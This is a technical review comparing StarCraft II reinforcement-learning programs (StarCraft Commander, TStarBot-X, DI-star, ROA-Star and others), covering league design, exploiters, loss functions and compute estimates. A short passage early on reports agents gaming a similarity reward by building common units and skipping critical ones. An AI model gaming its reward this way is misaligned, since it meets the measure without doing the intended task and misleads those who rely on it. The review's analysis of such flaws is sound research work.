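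Wang and colleagues did not compare leagues with and without branching, but later work at Tencent supports their diagnosis. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. One of their remedies closely resembles agent branching. An exploiter restarts from the latest main agent and follows one z with a high win rate until the next restart. They combined this with exploiters that start from the imitation-trained agent and try strategies the main agent carries out badly. Together, the two kinds were better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

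Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in rewarding similarity to z. An agent can collect much of the reward by producing the common units in the list and leaving out the critical ones. For strategies that the main agent followed badly, they therefore rewarded each correct item in the build order only until the first mistake. SCC's agents followed z only in part, and they may have been exploiting the reward in the same way, but the small number of examples could also explain their behavior.

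Because branching reduced the compute needed to train exploiters, inspir.ai could train several main agents. The first trained for about 58 days. The second started about 15 days after the first, from the same imitation-trained network, and caught up in about another 15 days. The third branched off from the first and trained for only about 15 days. All three finished with an Elo rating above 1,500, on a scale that puts the imitation-trained agent at 0. They all played differently, even the two that had started from the same weights, which made the league more varied.

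The second agent took 15 days to reach a level that the first had reached in about 30. This may be because it had strong opponents to practise against from the beginning, but one agent is not enough to establish that. The ratings should also be read with some caution, because they come from win rates between successive versions of the agents and can keep rising even while an agent only cycles through the same strategies.

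Games against the built-in bots give some independent evidence of progress. Wang and colleagues tested the final agent against all three races on Triton and two other maps. It won all its games against the elite bot and at least 96 of every 100 against the cheating bot. One of the maps, Catalyst, was missing from both the replays and the league. On that map, the imitation-trained agent had won only 8 of 100 games against the cheating bot playing Protoss, while the final agent won all 100. The agent had evidently learned skills from Terran-versus-Terran league games on one map that it could use on other maps and against other races. It is unknown how well those skills transfer against strong opponents, because every human the agent faced played Terran on Triton.

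### The claim of an order of magnitude less computation

Wang and colleagues compare the games and training samples used by SCC and AlphaStar. Each SCC agent ran about 1,000 games at once, its learner processed about 800 steps a second, and the agent gained 30 years of playing experience. The figures for an AlphaStar agent were 16,000 games, 50,000 steps a second and 200 years, or about 16, 63 and 7 times as many.

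The last ratio is based on a different version of AlphaStar from the other two. The 200 years come from the January 2019 post, in which DeepMind says each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play in 14 days of training. The 16,000 games and 50,000 steps are from the version in Nature, whose league ran for 44 days and gave each agent about 1,100 years of play. SCC's 30 years are therefore about a seventh of the January version's experience and about 1/37 of the Nature version's.

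The ratio of 63 has a different problem, which is that it compares all the steps AlphaStar's learner processed, including repeats, with only the new steps SCC collected. AlphaStar's learner processed 50,000 steps a second but used each one twice, so only 25,000 were new. SCC collected 144,000 new steps for each three-minute training step, or 800 a second. Its learner could then go over those steps repeatedly, but the number of times is not in the paper. If it used each step five times, as TStarBot-X did, it processed 4,000 a second, and AlphaStar's learner processed about 13 times as many.

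| Per agent | SCC | AlphaStar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games running at once | 1,000 | 16,000 (October) | 16 |
| Steps per second, as published | 800 | 50,000 (October) | 63 |
| New steps per second | 800 | 25,000 (October) | 31 |
| Years of play, as published | 30 | Up to 200 (January) | 7 |
| Years of play, with the October figure calculated | 30 | About 1,100 (October) | 37 |

SCC's published figure of 30 years of play seems closer to a typical agent's experience than to the maximum. Its steps were about 420 milliseconds apart on average, so at 800 steps a second an agent would gain about 0.9 years of play a day. At that rate, the main agent that trained for 58 days would have gained about 53 years and the one that trained for 15 days about 14. The average for the three main agents is about 36. DeepMind's "up to 200 years" for the January AlphaStar is explicitly a maximum, so it is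 better compared with SCC's 53 years, which is about a quarter as much experience on a task of similar scope.

"An order of magnitude" understates how much less experience SCC needed than the AlphaStar in Nature, but overstates the difference from the January version. SCC's longest-trained main agent trained on about 4 billion new steps. An AlphaStar agent in the 44-day league trained on about 95 billion, or 24 times as many, although it had to learn to play against three races and through a camera.

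SCC's total training computation in FLOP can't be calculated from what inspir.ai has published. Wang and colleagues say that GPUs computed the actions in training games, but they don't give the number or model of the GPUs used for playing or for learning. When there weren't enough GPUs for all the opponents in the league, some of the networks ran on CPUs. They also don't say how many exploiters trained alongside the main agents.

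Other programs don't give a reliable estimate of how many GPUs SCC used. Huang and colleagues processed 11,000 steps a second with 64 GPUs for each agent. At that rate, SCC's 800 steps a second would take about 5 GPUs. Han and colleagues' figures for TStarBot-X imply about 29 new steps a second for each of its 144 GPUs, so an SCC agent would need about 28. The difference comes from the size of the networks, the efficiency of the software and how often each program reuses its data, and SCC could have differed from both programs in any of these.

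An SCC agent still probably used at most a tenth of the computation of an AlphaStar agent in the 44-day league. The two policies are of similar size, so choosing an action probably took a similar amount of arithmetic, and SCC's agents chose far fewer actions. Updating the network probably also took less computation per sample, because SCC had no large separate value network and a smaller map to process, though using samples repeatedly would reduce that advantage. The difference in computation between the whole leagues is harder to judge, because AlphaStar trained twelve agents throughout and the number in SCC's league is unknown.

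## TStarBot-X: AlphaStar's method at a thirtieth of the scale

Han and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested how AlphaStar's league would do on their hardware before changing it. StarCraft Commander's designers changed the league without running that test. The Tencent league followed DeepMind's published design as closely as the team's resources allowed, but it settled on a couple of early attacks, so the team looked for changes that would keep it improving. The resulting program, TStarBot-X, beat Master and Grandmaster players. Tencent released the code and the trained networks, so outsiders can check the work.

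TStarBot-X has a much smaller task than the version of AlphaStar described in Nature. It plays Zerg against Zerg on one map, Kairos Junction, and reads the properties of all visible units without moving a camera.

### Hardware and network

The main run lasted 57 days and produced 25.7 million matches. It used 13,440 CPU cores and 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs, 96 to update the networks and 48 to choose actions. Each of the 96 GPUs received data from 70 games, so 6,720 games ran at once, compared with 192,000 in AlphaStar's league.

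Each of those 96 GPUs trained on 210 frames a second and received 43 new ones. Together they trained on about 20,000 frames a second, 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate, and received about 4,100 new ones, 1/73 of AlphaStar's. The reduction in arithmetic was larger than either ratio because each frame also passed through a smaller network. If the work per frame is proportional to the number of parameters, which is only roughly true, TStarBot-X's updates took about 1/160 as much arithmetic as AlphaStar's over the whole run.

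Part of this efficiency came after the first version of the paper, from November 2020, which describes 36 servers with eight V100s each, or 288 GPUs, consuming about 11,000 frames a second. In the April 2021 revision, half as many GPUs consumed nearly twice as many frames a second, although new frames were generated at almost the same rate.

The network has 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. Its policy has 17.25 million, about a third as many as AlphaStar's policy. To reduce the size, Han and colleagues removed some components, made layers smaller and used a single recurrent layer for memory. They also replaced the transformer that reads the build order with a recurrent layer, which did slightly better in imitation learning.

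The value network shrank far more, to about a thirtieth of the size of AlphaStar's. It shares the policy's layers and adds only 2.75 million parameters. AlphaStar's value network processes the opponent's full observations in the same detail as the agent's own, whereas TStarBot-X's receives a short list of numbers about the opponent, such as its resources, upgrades and unit counts, along with the z-statistic the opponent is following. The smaller network therefore still uses some of the hidden information that StarCraft Commander's value network apparently does without.

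### A weaker start from human games

TStarBot-X first learned to imitate 309,571 Zerg-against-Zerg replays in which at least one player had an MMR of 3,500 or more. The replays contain an all-purpose StarCraft II command called "smart", which means "attack" when a player clicks on an enemy and "set a meeting point for new units" when the player clicks on a Hatchery, the main Zerg building. Han and colleagues converted such commands into the specific action the player intended.

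Trained on the replays as they stood, the agent won 68 percent of its games against the elite bot. Most recorded actions are routine, while the decisions that determine a strategy, such as putting up a new type of building, may occur once in a game. Han and colleagues therefore changed how often the network saw each kind of action, a technique called importance sampling. They reduced the weight of doing nothing to 0.2 and of "smart" commands to 0.25. Any action *a* that occurred less than once per replay on average received the weight

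w(a) = min(N / n(a), 10),

where N is the number of replays and n(a) is the number of times the action occurs in all of them. An action that players used 100,000 times would get a weight of about 3.1, and one that they used 10,000 times would get the maximum of 10. Because the network has a memory, it has to train on continuous stretches of play. The program therefore chose stretches in proportion to the sum of their weights, and then applied the individual weights when it updated the network.

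Importance sampling raised the win rate from 68 to 85 percent, and further training on 1,500 replays that included a player above 6,200 MMR raised it to 90 percent. The team chose a network that had trained for 43 hours on all 144 GPUs. This stage used about 6,200 GPU-hours, 3 percent of the league's GPU time.

Even so, TStarBot-X's imitation-trained agent was much weaker than AlphaStar's, which played at the level of the ladder's Diamond league. TStarBot-X's lost about half its games against players in Platinum, one league lower. Han and colleagues suspect that the smaller network and the restriction to Zerg-against-Zerg replays caused the gap. The weakness affected later training, because AlphaStar's method restarts exploiters from the imitation-trained agent and penalizes the other agents for deviating from it.

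### Why the close copy stalled

"AlphaStar Surrogate", Han and colleagues' copy of DeepMind's league, had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, either a rush with zerglings (cheap, fast fighters that every Zerg player can build at the start) or a push with roaches, which are sturdier. The other agents in the league also used few kinds of units and upgrades. An attempt with an earlier network ran for more than 20 days without producing much more variety.

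The exploiters were the main problem. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter could train for up to 4 billion steps, which took about a day, before it restarted from the imitation-trained agent. On Tencent's hardware, an exploiter with 16 GPUs consumed about 3,400 frames a second, so 4 billion steps would have taken 14 days, and a 57-day run would have fit only four attempts. With shorter attempts, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and the gap widened during training. The main agent could beat a weak attempt at an unusual strategy without learning how to counter the strategy itself.

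| | Frames consumed per second | New frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Any AlphaStar agent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| TStarBot-X's main agent (32 GPUs) | 6,720 | 1,376 |
| Exploiter in AlphaStar Surrogate (16 GPUs) | 3,360 | 688 |
| Exploiter in the final league (8 GPUs) | 1,680 | 344 |

Tencent's division of the hardware made the problem worse. DeepMind gave every agent the same resources, but AlphaStar Surrogate's main agent had twice as many GPUs as each exploiter. The exploiters, which already started from a weaker position, therefore had to keep up with an opponent that trained twice as fast. An equal division would have matched AlphaStar more closely, and training might have stalled later or less severely.

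The z-statistic also failed to keep the strategies varied. In the first version of the paper, Han and colleagues report that the main agent moved away from human build orders during training, and that giving it a different z barely changed its strategy. As in AlphaStar, the agent was rewarded for following z in only some games. When the team applied the reward in every game for a two-day test, the build orders stayed closer to human ones, but the agent improved much more slowly.

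AlphaStar's own training complicates this diagnosis. Its main exploiters also rarely caught up with its main agents late in training, as Han and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper, so a league can succeed even when its main exploiters fall behind. But AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving, and the smaller league may have lacked league exploiters like these.

AlphaStar's Zerg agent also used few kinds of unit. Han and colleagues counted the units in its recorded games against people and found that against Zerg it built only roaches, zerglings, queens and ravagers (an upgraded roach). It used a few other units against Terran and Protoss. AlphaStar Surrogate had settled on nearly the same list. In the first version of their paper, Han and colleagues suggested that the best way to play Zerg against Zerg may not need much variety. If so, the narrow range of units was due more to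 the choice of race than to the lack of hardware.

### Exploiters that keep their progress

Han and colleagues first gave the exploiters different starting points. They trained six more versions of the imitation agent, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy:

- hydralisks, ground units that can shoot at aircraft
- lurkers, which attack from underground
- mutalisks, which fly
- the Nydus Network, which moves an army through tunnels
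- Tunneling Claws, an upgrade that lets roaches move underground
- the worker rush, an immediate attack with the workers that normally gather resources.

An exploiter that starts from the mutalisk version doesn't have to discover aircraft by trial and error.

TStarBot-X also lets exploiters build on earlier ones. When an exploiter finishes a training period, the program saves a copy and chooses a starting point for the next period. The candidates are saved exploiters that no later exploiter has continued from and that win between 20 and 50 percent of their games against the current main agent. The program picks the one with the highest win rate. If there are no candidates, the exploiter returns to its imitation-trained starting point.

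Suppose the first exploiter's win rate against the main agent falls within the range, so the second continues from it. The second then beats the main agent more than half the time. No exploiter is left within the range, so the third starts afresh. By the next period, the main agent has partly learned to counter the second exploiter, whose win rate has fallen to 48 percent. The third exploiter's is 40 percent. The fourth continues from the second, and the third remains available for later.

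The upper limit of 50 percent keeps the league from filling with very strong versions of one attack. The first version of the paper reports that Han and colleagues also tried always continuing from the best exploiter. When training periods were short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies entered the league in quick succession and distorted the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. A main agent can also learn a defence that is too specific. For a while, TStarBot-X's main agent built defences against flying units whenever its opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no flying units, because one strong exploiter built a wall and then early mutalisks.

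The final league had eight exploiters with eight GPUs each. Six started from the specialised agents and two from the general one, and all followed the rule for continuing from earlier exploiters. Each training period lasted from 12 hours to about a day. By the end, the league held 124 saved main agents, 452 exploiters and the seven imitation-trained agents. Han and colleagues played about half of these agents against one another, with 100 games for each pair and about 4 million games in total. The exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout the run.

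Exploiters also fell behind in Huang and colleagues' later copy of AlphaStar's league. This result supports the diagnosis but isn't fully independent, because Xipeng Wu and Hongsheng Yu were on both that team and the TStarBot-X team.

### Six rules in the loss function

More varied exploiters made the main agent's task harder, since it now had to find an answer to each of them. Some answers depend on facts that a human learns by reading the unit descriptions. To save the agent from discovering these by trial and error, Han and colleagues wrote six rules and added them to the quantity that training minimises, the loss:

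L = L_V-trace + L_UPGO + L_entropy + L_distill + L_RGPS + L_DAPO

The first four terms follow AlphaStar, including L_distill, which penalises drifting from the imitation-trained agent. L_RGPS, which stands for rule-guided policy search, adds the rules. The last term, L_DAPO, penalises drifting from the main agent's previous version.

Both added terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

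KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when p and q are the same, and it becomes large when q gives a low probability to an action that p favours. For the rules,

L_RGPS = KL(π_expert ‖ π) if the situation triggers a rule, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the policy in training and π_expert contains the action probabilities that the rule prescribes.

| Action | When the rule applies |
|---|---|
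| Morph Lair | The agent has seen that the opponent has done so |
| Morph Overseer | The agent has seen an enemy lurker |
| Build Lurker Den | The agent has seen an enemy lurker |
| Build Spire or Hydralisk Den | The agent has seen an enemy air unit |
| Train Viper | The agent has seen many enemy lurkers |
| Morph Hive | The rule for training a viper applies |

The Morph Lair rule shows why such help is useful. Hydralisks work well against mutalisks, but a Zerg player can't train them until they have upgraded, or "morphed", a Hatchery into a Lair and then built a Hydralisk Den. The upgrade uses resources and doesn't win any fights by itself, so its benefit appears much later. It is also one decision among thousands of steps in a game. An agent with few games to learn from will rarely try the whole sequence at a time when it helps, and the reinforcement learning terms can only strengthen actions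 that the agent has tried.

Suppose the agent sees that its opponent has a Lair. The rule can assign Morph Lair a probability of 1 and every other action 0. The KL divergence then reduces to −log π(Morph Lair). The penalty is 6.9 if the policy gives Morph Lair a probability of 0.1 percent, 0.7 at 50 percent, and 0.05 at 95 percent. Training therefore pushes the probability up strongly at first, even if the agent has never morphed a Lair in that situation, and more weakly as the agent learns to do it.

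TStarBot-X's rules affect only the main agent's training. The finished network chooses its own actions, unlike OpenAI Five, which left some decisions to scripts during play. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not be optimal, and rely on the other loss terms to correct the agent where following a rule loses games. In the first version of the paper, they add that the rules can be dropped once the agent has explored the situations they cover.

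### A penalty with a moving reference

AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from human play assumes that the imitation-trained agent is a good guide. TStarBot-X's main agent soon became much stronger than its imitation-trained starting point, so Han and colleagues concluded that staying close to it was slowing improvement. They adapted a technique called divergence-augmented policy optimization (DAPO), which penalises the main agent for moving away from the copy of itself that it saved at the end of the previous training period, about 12 hours earlier:

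L_DAPO = KL(π_previous ‖ π)

The reference improves along with the agent, so the penalty limits how much the agent changes in one period without keeping it at its original level. The penalty applies only to the first four minutes of a game.

It is not entirely clear why DAPO worked. The published formula still includes the penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained agent, and adding a second penalty doesn't loosen the first. DAPO may have helped mainly by stopping the main agent from forgetting what it had recently learned. The team may also have reduced the weight of the older penalty when it added the new one, but the formula shows no weights.

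### What the ablations measured

To measure how much each change contributed, Han and colleagues trained four leagues for seven days each on the full 144 GPUs. The first used AlphaStar Surrogate, the second used the new exploiters, the third used the new exploiters and the rules, and the fourth used all three changes. Together these runs took about 97,000 GPU-hours, about half as many as the final 57-day run, and the totals for that run don't include them.

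They compared the leagues by relative population performance, a measure DeepMind had also used. It treats the comparison as a game in which two sides each secretly choose an agent from their own league, mixing their choices so that the other side can't gain by predicting them. The measure is the average result when both sides choose as well as possible, so adding copies of a good agent doesn't improve a league's result. To calculate it, they played 100 games between each agent in one league and each agent in the other.

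| Change | Effect on main agents | Effect on the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| New exploiters | Clear gain | Slight gain |
| Rules added | Slight gain | Slight gain |
| DAPO added | Large gain | Large gain |

Han and colleagues give two reasons why the new exploiters hardly improved the league as a whole. Early in training the main agent is weak, so exploiters soon exceed the 50 percent limit and return to their starting points, much as they do in AlphaStar's league. Each new exploiter also had half as many GPUs as an exploiter in AlphaStar Surrogate. Continuing from earlier exploiters should matter more once the main agent is strong, so a seven-day test may understate its benefit. The new exploiters did use many more kinds of units, upgrades and buildings.

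The rules made the main agent take the prescribed actions more often but had only a small effect on its strength. Han and colleagues attribute the small effect to the rules covering few situations.

DAPO had the largest effect, but the team tested it only in a league that already had the new exploiters and the rules, never by adding it alone to AlphaStar Surrogate. If the penalty for drifting from a weak imitation agent was the main obstacle, much of the original design might have worked with DAPO and without those other additions. The abstract calls the proposed techniques "necessary", but these tests show only that each one helped when added in that order. The paper also describes only one seven-day league for each combination, so differences between runs could account for some of the smaller gains.

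The 57-day run doesn't settle the matter either. It used the new exploiters and the rules for 42 days and added DAPO for the last 15. The agents' ratings rose faster in those 15 days, which also included all the reported games against Master and Grandmaster players. Han and colleagues call this schedule an empirical choice and say that repeating the run with other settings would be expensive. They did not do a second run without DAPO, train a copy of AlphaStar's league for 57 days, or test one against people.

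### The disagreement with StarCraft Commander

Wang and colleagues say that StarCraft Commander (SCC) reached its level without any hand-crafted rules. SCC also had no equivalent of DAPO, which casts doubt on Han and colleagues' claim that their techniques were necessary. However, the programs differ in several other ways that could explain why one team felt it needed more help.

| | TStarBot-X | SCC |
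|---|---|---|
| Race | Zerg | Terran |
| Parameters | 20 million | 49 million |
| Imitation agent's win rate against the elite bot | 90% | 97% |
| Main agents | 1 | 3 |
| New frames per second for a main agent | 1,376 | 800 |
| New starting point for exploiters | An earlier exploiter that can still win games | The current main agent |
| Hand-written rules | 6 | None |

A shortage of experience is an unlikely explanation, since TStarBot-X's main agent received about 1.7 times as many new frames per second as each SCC agent. The learning algorithm doesn't seem important either. SCC used PPO and TStarBot-X used V-trace, but Han and colleagues saw little difference when they replaced V-trace with PPO for five days.

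The strength of the imitation agent is a more likely explanation. SCC was also penalized for drifting from its imitation-trained agent, and it kept improving even though the reference stayed fixed. This fits Han and colleagues' account, in which the penalty does harm because the reference agent is weak. The two imitation agents' win rates against the elite bot differ by only seven points, and the bot played different races in the two tests. But TStarBot-X's record against Platinum players shows that an agent can beat the bot in 90 percent of games and still be quite weak. SCC's larger network may have contributed to both its better imitation and its later progress.

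Race could matter too. Han and colleagues think that playing only Zerg against Zerg makes new strategies harder to find, and AlphaStar's narrow choice of units in those games is consistent with this. Neither team trained its program with the other's race, so the effect of race is still uncertain.

The two papers agree more about league design than their claims suggest. Both teams found that exploiters restarting from the imitation-trained agent fell too far behind, and both started new exploiters from stronger agents instead. SCC's method, agent branching, copies the main agent, so its exploiters start as strong as their target. SCC therefore shows that a different fix from TStarBot-X's, combined with a better starting agent, can succeed without hand-written rules, but not that AlphaStar's league works unchanged on a small budget. Han and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the rules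 made little difference to TStarBot-X.

SCC's engineers also drew on human knowledge when they picked human strategies for exploiters. A hand-picked strategy reduces trial and error by giving the agent an example to imitate, while a rule such as Morph Lair does so by prescribing the response to something the agent has seen.

Each team was responding to an early version of the other's paper. In April 2021, Han and colleagues complained that the SCC paper lacked a thorough assessment of its changes and left many experimental details unclear. Only the December 2020 version was public then, and Wang and colleagues published a much longer one in June. Wang and colleagues cite TStarBot-X as a 2020 paper. The version from that year had no DAPO, and its main comparison with AlphaStar's league was a five-day test that counted the kinds of units each league produced but did not measure which league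 was stronger.

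## DI-star and other open StarCraft II programs

DI-star is a StarCraft II program from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and OpenDILab, its open-source platform for decision-making AI. Its developers rebuilt AlphaStar's method for Zerg-against-Zerg games, as Tencent had done with TStarBot-X, and adopted one of Tencent's fixes. They opened a public repository in July 2021 and had added the training code by January 2022. They ask other researchers to cite the repository rather than a paper, and most of what is known about the training comes from their guide, *guidance to small scale training*.

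### How DI-star learned

DI-star first learned to imitate 160,000 replays by players above 4,000 MMR. Training took two days on 56 Nvidia A100 GPUs, with 1,792 CPU cores decoding the replays. The agent then won 87 of 100 games against the elite bot. Further training on 7,000 replays by players above 5,800 MMR raised its wins to 97. TStarBot-X's imitation agent, trained on almost twice as many replays, won 90 percent and played at about Platinum level. DI-star's developers rate their imitation agent one league higher, at Diamond, in the project description copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

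DI-star's network follows AlphaStar's layout. The developers chose their changes based on the imitation-trained agent's win rate against the built-in bot, and many of them suit Zerg in particular. AlphaStar could select at most 64 units at once, but a Zerg player can own more than a hundred, so DI-star's last selection step adds every remaining unit to which the network gives a higher probability than stopping. DI-star also has a new input showing which kinds of orders the player's units are already carrying out. This greatly reduced duplicate buildings.

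The z-statistics taken from human games needed more editing. In Zerg-against-Zerg games, zerglings can fill most of the build order, so the developers kept only eight zergling orders. They also dropped seven mostly defensive actions from the record of what the human built, because players usually take them in response to a particular attack. In test games, the agent stops following z once the game has lasted longer than the human one. Otherwise, an agent whose early rush had failed would keep trying to follow the plan from a human game that had ended by that point.

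Four agents then trained in a league: a main agent, a main exploiter, a league exploiter and an "expert exploiter", which replaced AlphaStar's second league exploiter. The expert exploiter follows one group of hand-picked strategies at a time, such as mutalisk strategies. The agents played on seven maps for the first half of training and three for the rest. Late in training, the main and league exploiters restarted from earlier versions of the main agent, an idea the developers credit to TStarBot-X. They had found that an exploiter restarting from the imitation-trained agent at that stage had almost no chance of catching up.

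That experience helps explain why Tencent's close copy of AlphaStar's league stalled. The copy's unequal division of GPUs is unlikely to be the whole reason, because DI-star gave each of its four agents 32 GPUs, and exploiters that restarted from the imitation agent still fell behind.

DI-star's guide also lists nothing like TStarBot-X's six hand-written rules. Both programs play Zerg against Zerg, so the choice of race alone is unlikely to have made such rules necessary. DI-star did use human knowledge in its edited z-statistics and hand-picked strategies. Its code has an option for DAPO, the penalty that helped TStarBot-X most, but the guide doesn't show whether the main run used it.

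### A short run with many games

SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had played 100 million games in five weeks but did not specify the hardware. The training guide lists 128 A100 GPUs to update the networks and about 10,000 CPU cores to play the games. The guide gives the training time as two months, but its 2.2 million updates at about 1.5 seconds each would take only 38 days, close to SenseTime's figure. Interruptions might account for the remaining weeks.

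Each update used 192 sequences of 64 steps per agent, so the four agents trained on about 1.1 × 10^11 steps over the whole run, counting repeats.

| | DI-star | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 128 A100s | 144 V100s |
| CPU cores | About 10,000 | 13,440 |
| Length of run | 35 to 38 days | 57 days |
| Games | 100 million | 25.7 million |
| Games per day | 2.9 million | 0.45 million |
| Steps used in training, with repeats | 1.1 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
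| Steps used per game | 1,100 | 3,900 |

DI-star's run was shorter than TStarBot-X's but produced almost four times as many games, at more than six times the daily rate. Both runs trained on nearly the same number of steps, counting reuse. TStarBot-X collected about 800 steps per game and used each one about five times. If DI-star collected a similar number per game, it used each one only about 1.4 times. AlphaStar's league trained on 2.3 × 10^12 steps for three races, about 20 times as many as either run.

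The figure of 100 million games seems high, because each of the 10,000 cores would have had to finish a game every five minutes, more than eight times TStarBot-X's rate per core. Shorter games, faster software or a looser way of counting games could explain the difference. If the run lasted 38 days, it used about 117,000 GPU-hours, compared with TStarBot-X's 197,000, although its A100s were faster than TStarBot-X's V100s.

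The announcement gives a duration and a game count, but neither SenseTime nor the guide discloses the computation used for earlier experiments, a FLOP total, or whether the five-week run produced the publicly downloadable networks. Nobody outside the project can therefore work out the full cost of developing DI-star.

### What "open" means in practice

Anyone can read and modify DI-star's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so other researchers can check the published list of changes against the program. DeepMind released less of AlphaStar. The repository contains the network designs and code for learning from recorded games, but not the code for online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by playing new games.

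People can also play against the trained agent and look for weaknesses that its developers never tested. They need a copy of StarCraft II and preferably a GPU, since the agent may respond too slowly without one. The download includes the Diamond-level imitation agent, a default agent that the developers rate at Master or Grandmaster level, and four others that favour particular strategies, such as massed mutalisks or an early roach attack. All six play only Zerg against Zerg. The developers fixed the game at version 4.10.0 because a patch in March 2022 badly affected the agents' performance. SenseTime acknowledges elsewhere that the quality of AI play still varies greatly between races.

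Repeating the training is much harder. The developers provide a reduced version for one PC with 32 GB of memory and an 8 GB graphics card. It learns from 9,000 replays, and each update uses 64 steps, compared with 21,504 in the full imitation run. They suggest testing the result against the level 3 bot, whereas the full imitation agent was tested against the level 7 "elite" bot. A student can run every stage of the method with the small version, but training a Grandmaster-level agent would still exceed a student's budget.

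Nobody appears to have published an independent retraining of DI-star to its reported level, but other researchers have reused the finished network. In *TacticCraft*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) froze DI-star's weights and added a small network to each output head. These networks take nine numbers describing a desired style of play and adjust the scores DI-star gives to its possible actions. After brief training, the adapted agents won 81 to 89 percent of their games against the level 10 bot, the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. Much longer training reduced their win rate to between 14 and 18 percent, a drop Ma and colleagues attribute to the agents specialising in particular tactics. The experiment shows that others can build on a released network with little additional training, but it doesn't reproduce DI-star's original training.

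### What little hardware buys

Some researchers have tried to run AlphaStar's method on ordinary equipment. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller program with imitation learning, reinforcement learning and a league. The developers warn in the notes to *mini AlphaStar* that even this version is hardly trainable on a laptop, and they recommend a server with a GPU. Its agent won 85 percent of its games against the level 1 bot, according to SourcePulse's *mini-AlphaStar* summary. That bot is the game's weakest, so a program can have nearly all of AlphaStar's components and still play very badly.

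A simpler task can partly make up for limited hardware. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022) used one machine with 4 GPUs and 48 CPU threads. Their hierarchical method divided decisions between levels instead of choosing every detailed action with one policy. Huang and colleagues say the resulting agent can defeat the built-in AI with very few computational resources. They also note that no early reinforcement learning agent that relied on hand-written rules in the full game was competitive with people.

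Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, used a computer with a single GPU. He notes that the two larger projects based on AlphaStar, TStarBot-X and DI-star, also reduced the task, to a single match-up. They still needed well over a hundred GPUs for more than a month.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), DeepMind's project on offline reinforcement learning, trains agents only on recorded games, which avoids running thousands of new ones. An offline agent can learn which recorded actions tended to lead to wins, but it can't try an action of its own and see how an opponent responds. Offline training therefore omits the league, the part of AlphaStar's training that needs most of the CPU cores.

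### ROA-Star: a test with equal hardware

Tencent's ROA-Star, which Huang and colleagues trained with their new exploiters, is the strongest evidence that AlphaStar's method could be improved. It plays Protoss against Protoss on one map, and it won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional. Training used 256 V100 GPUs and 18,400 CPU cores for 50 days, split equally among four agents. That is about 307,000 GPU-hours, more than TStarBot-X or DI-star used.

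Besides the exploiters, the main change was to teach agents to infer what the opponent was doing. During imitation learning, the engineers trained one network to compress what the agent could see of the enemy into a short description, and a second to predict hidden facts from that description, such as the number of enemy units of each type and which technologies were in development. Replays contain the true answers, so both networks could be trained on the prediction errors. The first network then stayed fixed throughout league training and supplied its description to the agent.

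The same predictions gave agents a reason to scout. The engineers measured the prediction error by cross-entropy,

H = −Σ yᵢ log Pᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ is the predicted probability. Every 30 seconds, the agent received a reward equal to the largest fall in H over that period, or zero if H had not fallen. Suppose scouting raises the probability given to one true fact from 20 to 80 percent. H falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so the agent earns 1.39. An agent would otherwise get credit for a scouting trip only if it helped win the game many minutes later.

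In a five-day test, this addition raised the main agent's win rate against one Stalker-based strategy from 22 to 52 percent, and against three other strategies by 6 to 10 points. The engineers then trained the full ROA-Star and their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days each on the same hardware. ROA-Star's main agent won 84 percent of its games against all agents from both leagues, compared with 70 percent for the copy. Against its toughest opponent, it won 44 percent, while the copy won 1 percent.

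Since hardware, race and map were the same, the difference must come from the method or its settings. But it may not carry over to AlphaStar at full scale. AlphaStar's main exploiters could train for up to 4 billion steps before restarting, which would take more than four days at the Tencent copy's speed of 11,000 steps a second. Ten days would allow only two full attempts. ROA-Star's main exploiters restarted after at most 400 million steps, and if the copy used that limit too, each attempt could last only a tenth as long as DeepMind allowed. Either limit would have put the copy's exploiters at a disadvantage compared with AlphaStar's.

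Huang and colleagues say ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude less resources" than AlphaStar, but their figures show a smaller difference. ROA-Star's main agent trained on 4.4 × 10^10 steps, about a quarter of the 1.9 × 10^11 for an AlphaStar agent, and used slightly more CPU cores. The gap in steps widens to a factor of about 13 across all agents, mostly because AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents and ROA-Star's four.

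### Language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to play StarCraft II. The models have learned a good deal about strategy from text, so they can give sensible orders without playing any training games, but they are slow. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), Ma, Mi and colleagues introduced the text interface on which several later agents build, and condensed the stream of game information into summaries so that the model could decide faster. Ordinary code carries out the details of an order, such as where to put a building. The benchmark *Orak* (2025) avoids the speed problem by pausing the game while the model computes its next action.

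Ma, Mi and colleagues argue that their language-model agent is better than AlphaStar at adapting its army to the enemy's. They show AlphaStar's Zerg agent building roaches against Protoss forces that counter them, and their own agent choosing suitable units against Zerg. But AlphaStar played people in those games, while their agent played the built-in AI, which does far less to hide or change its plans.

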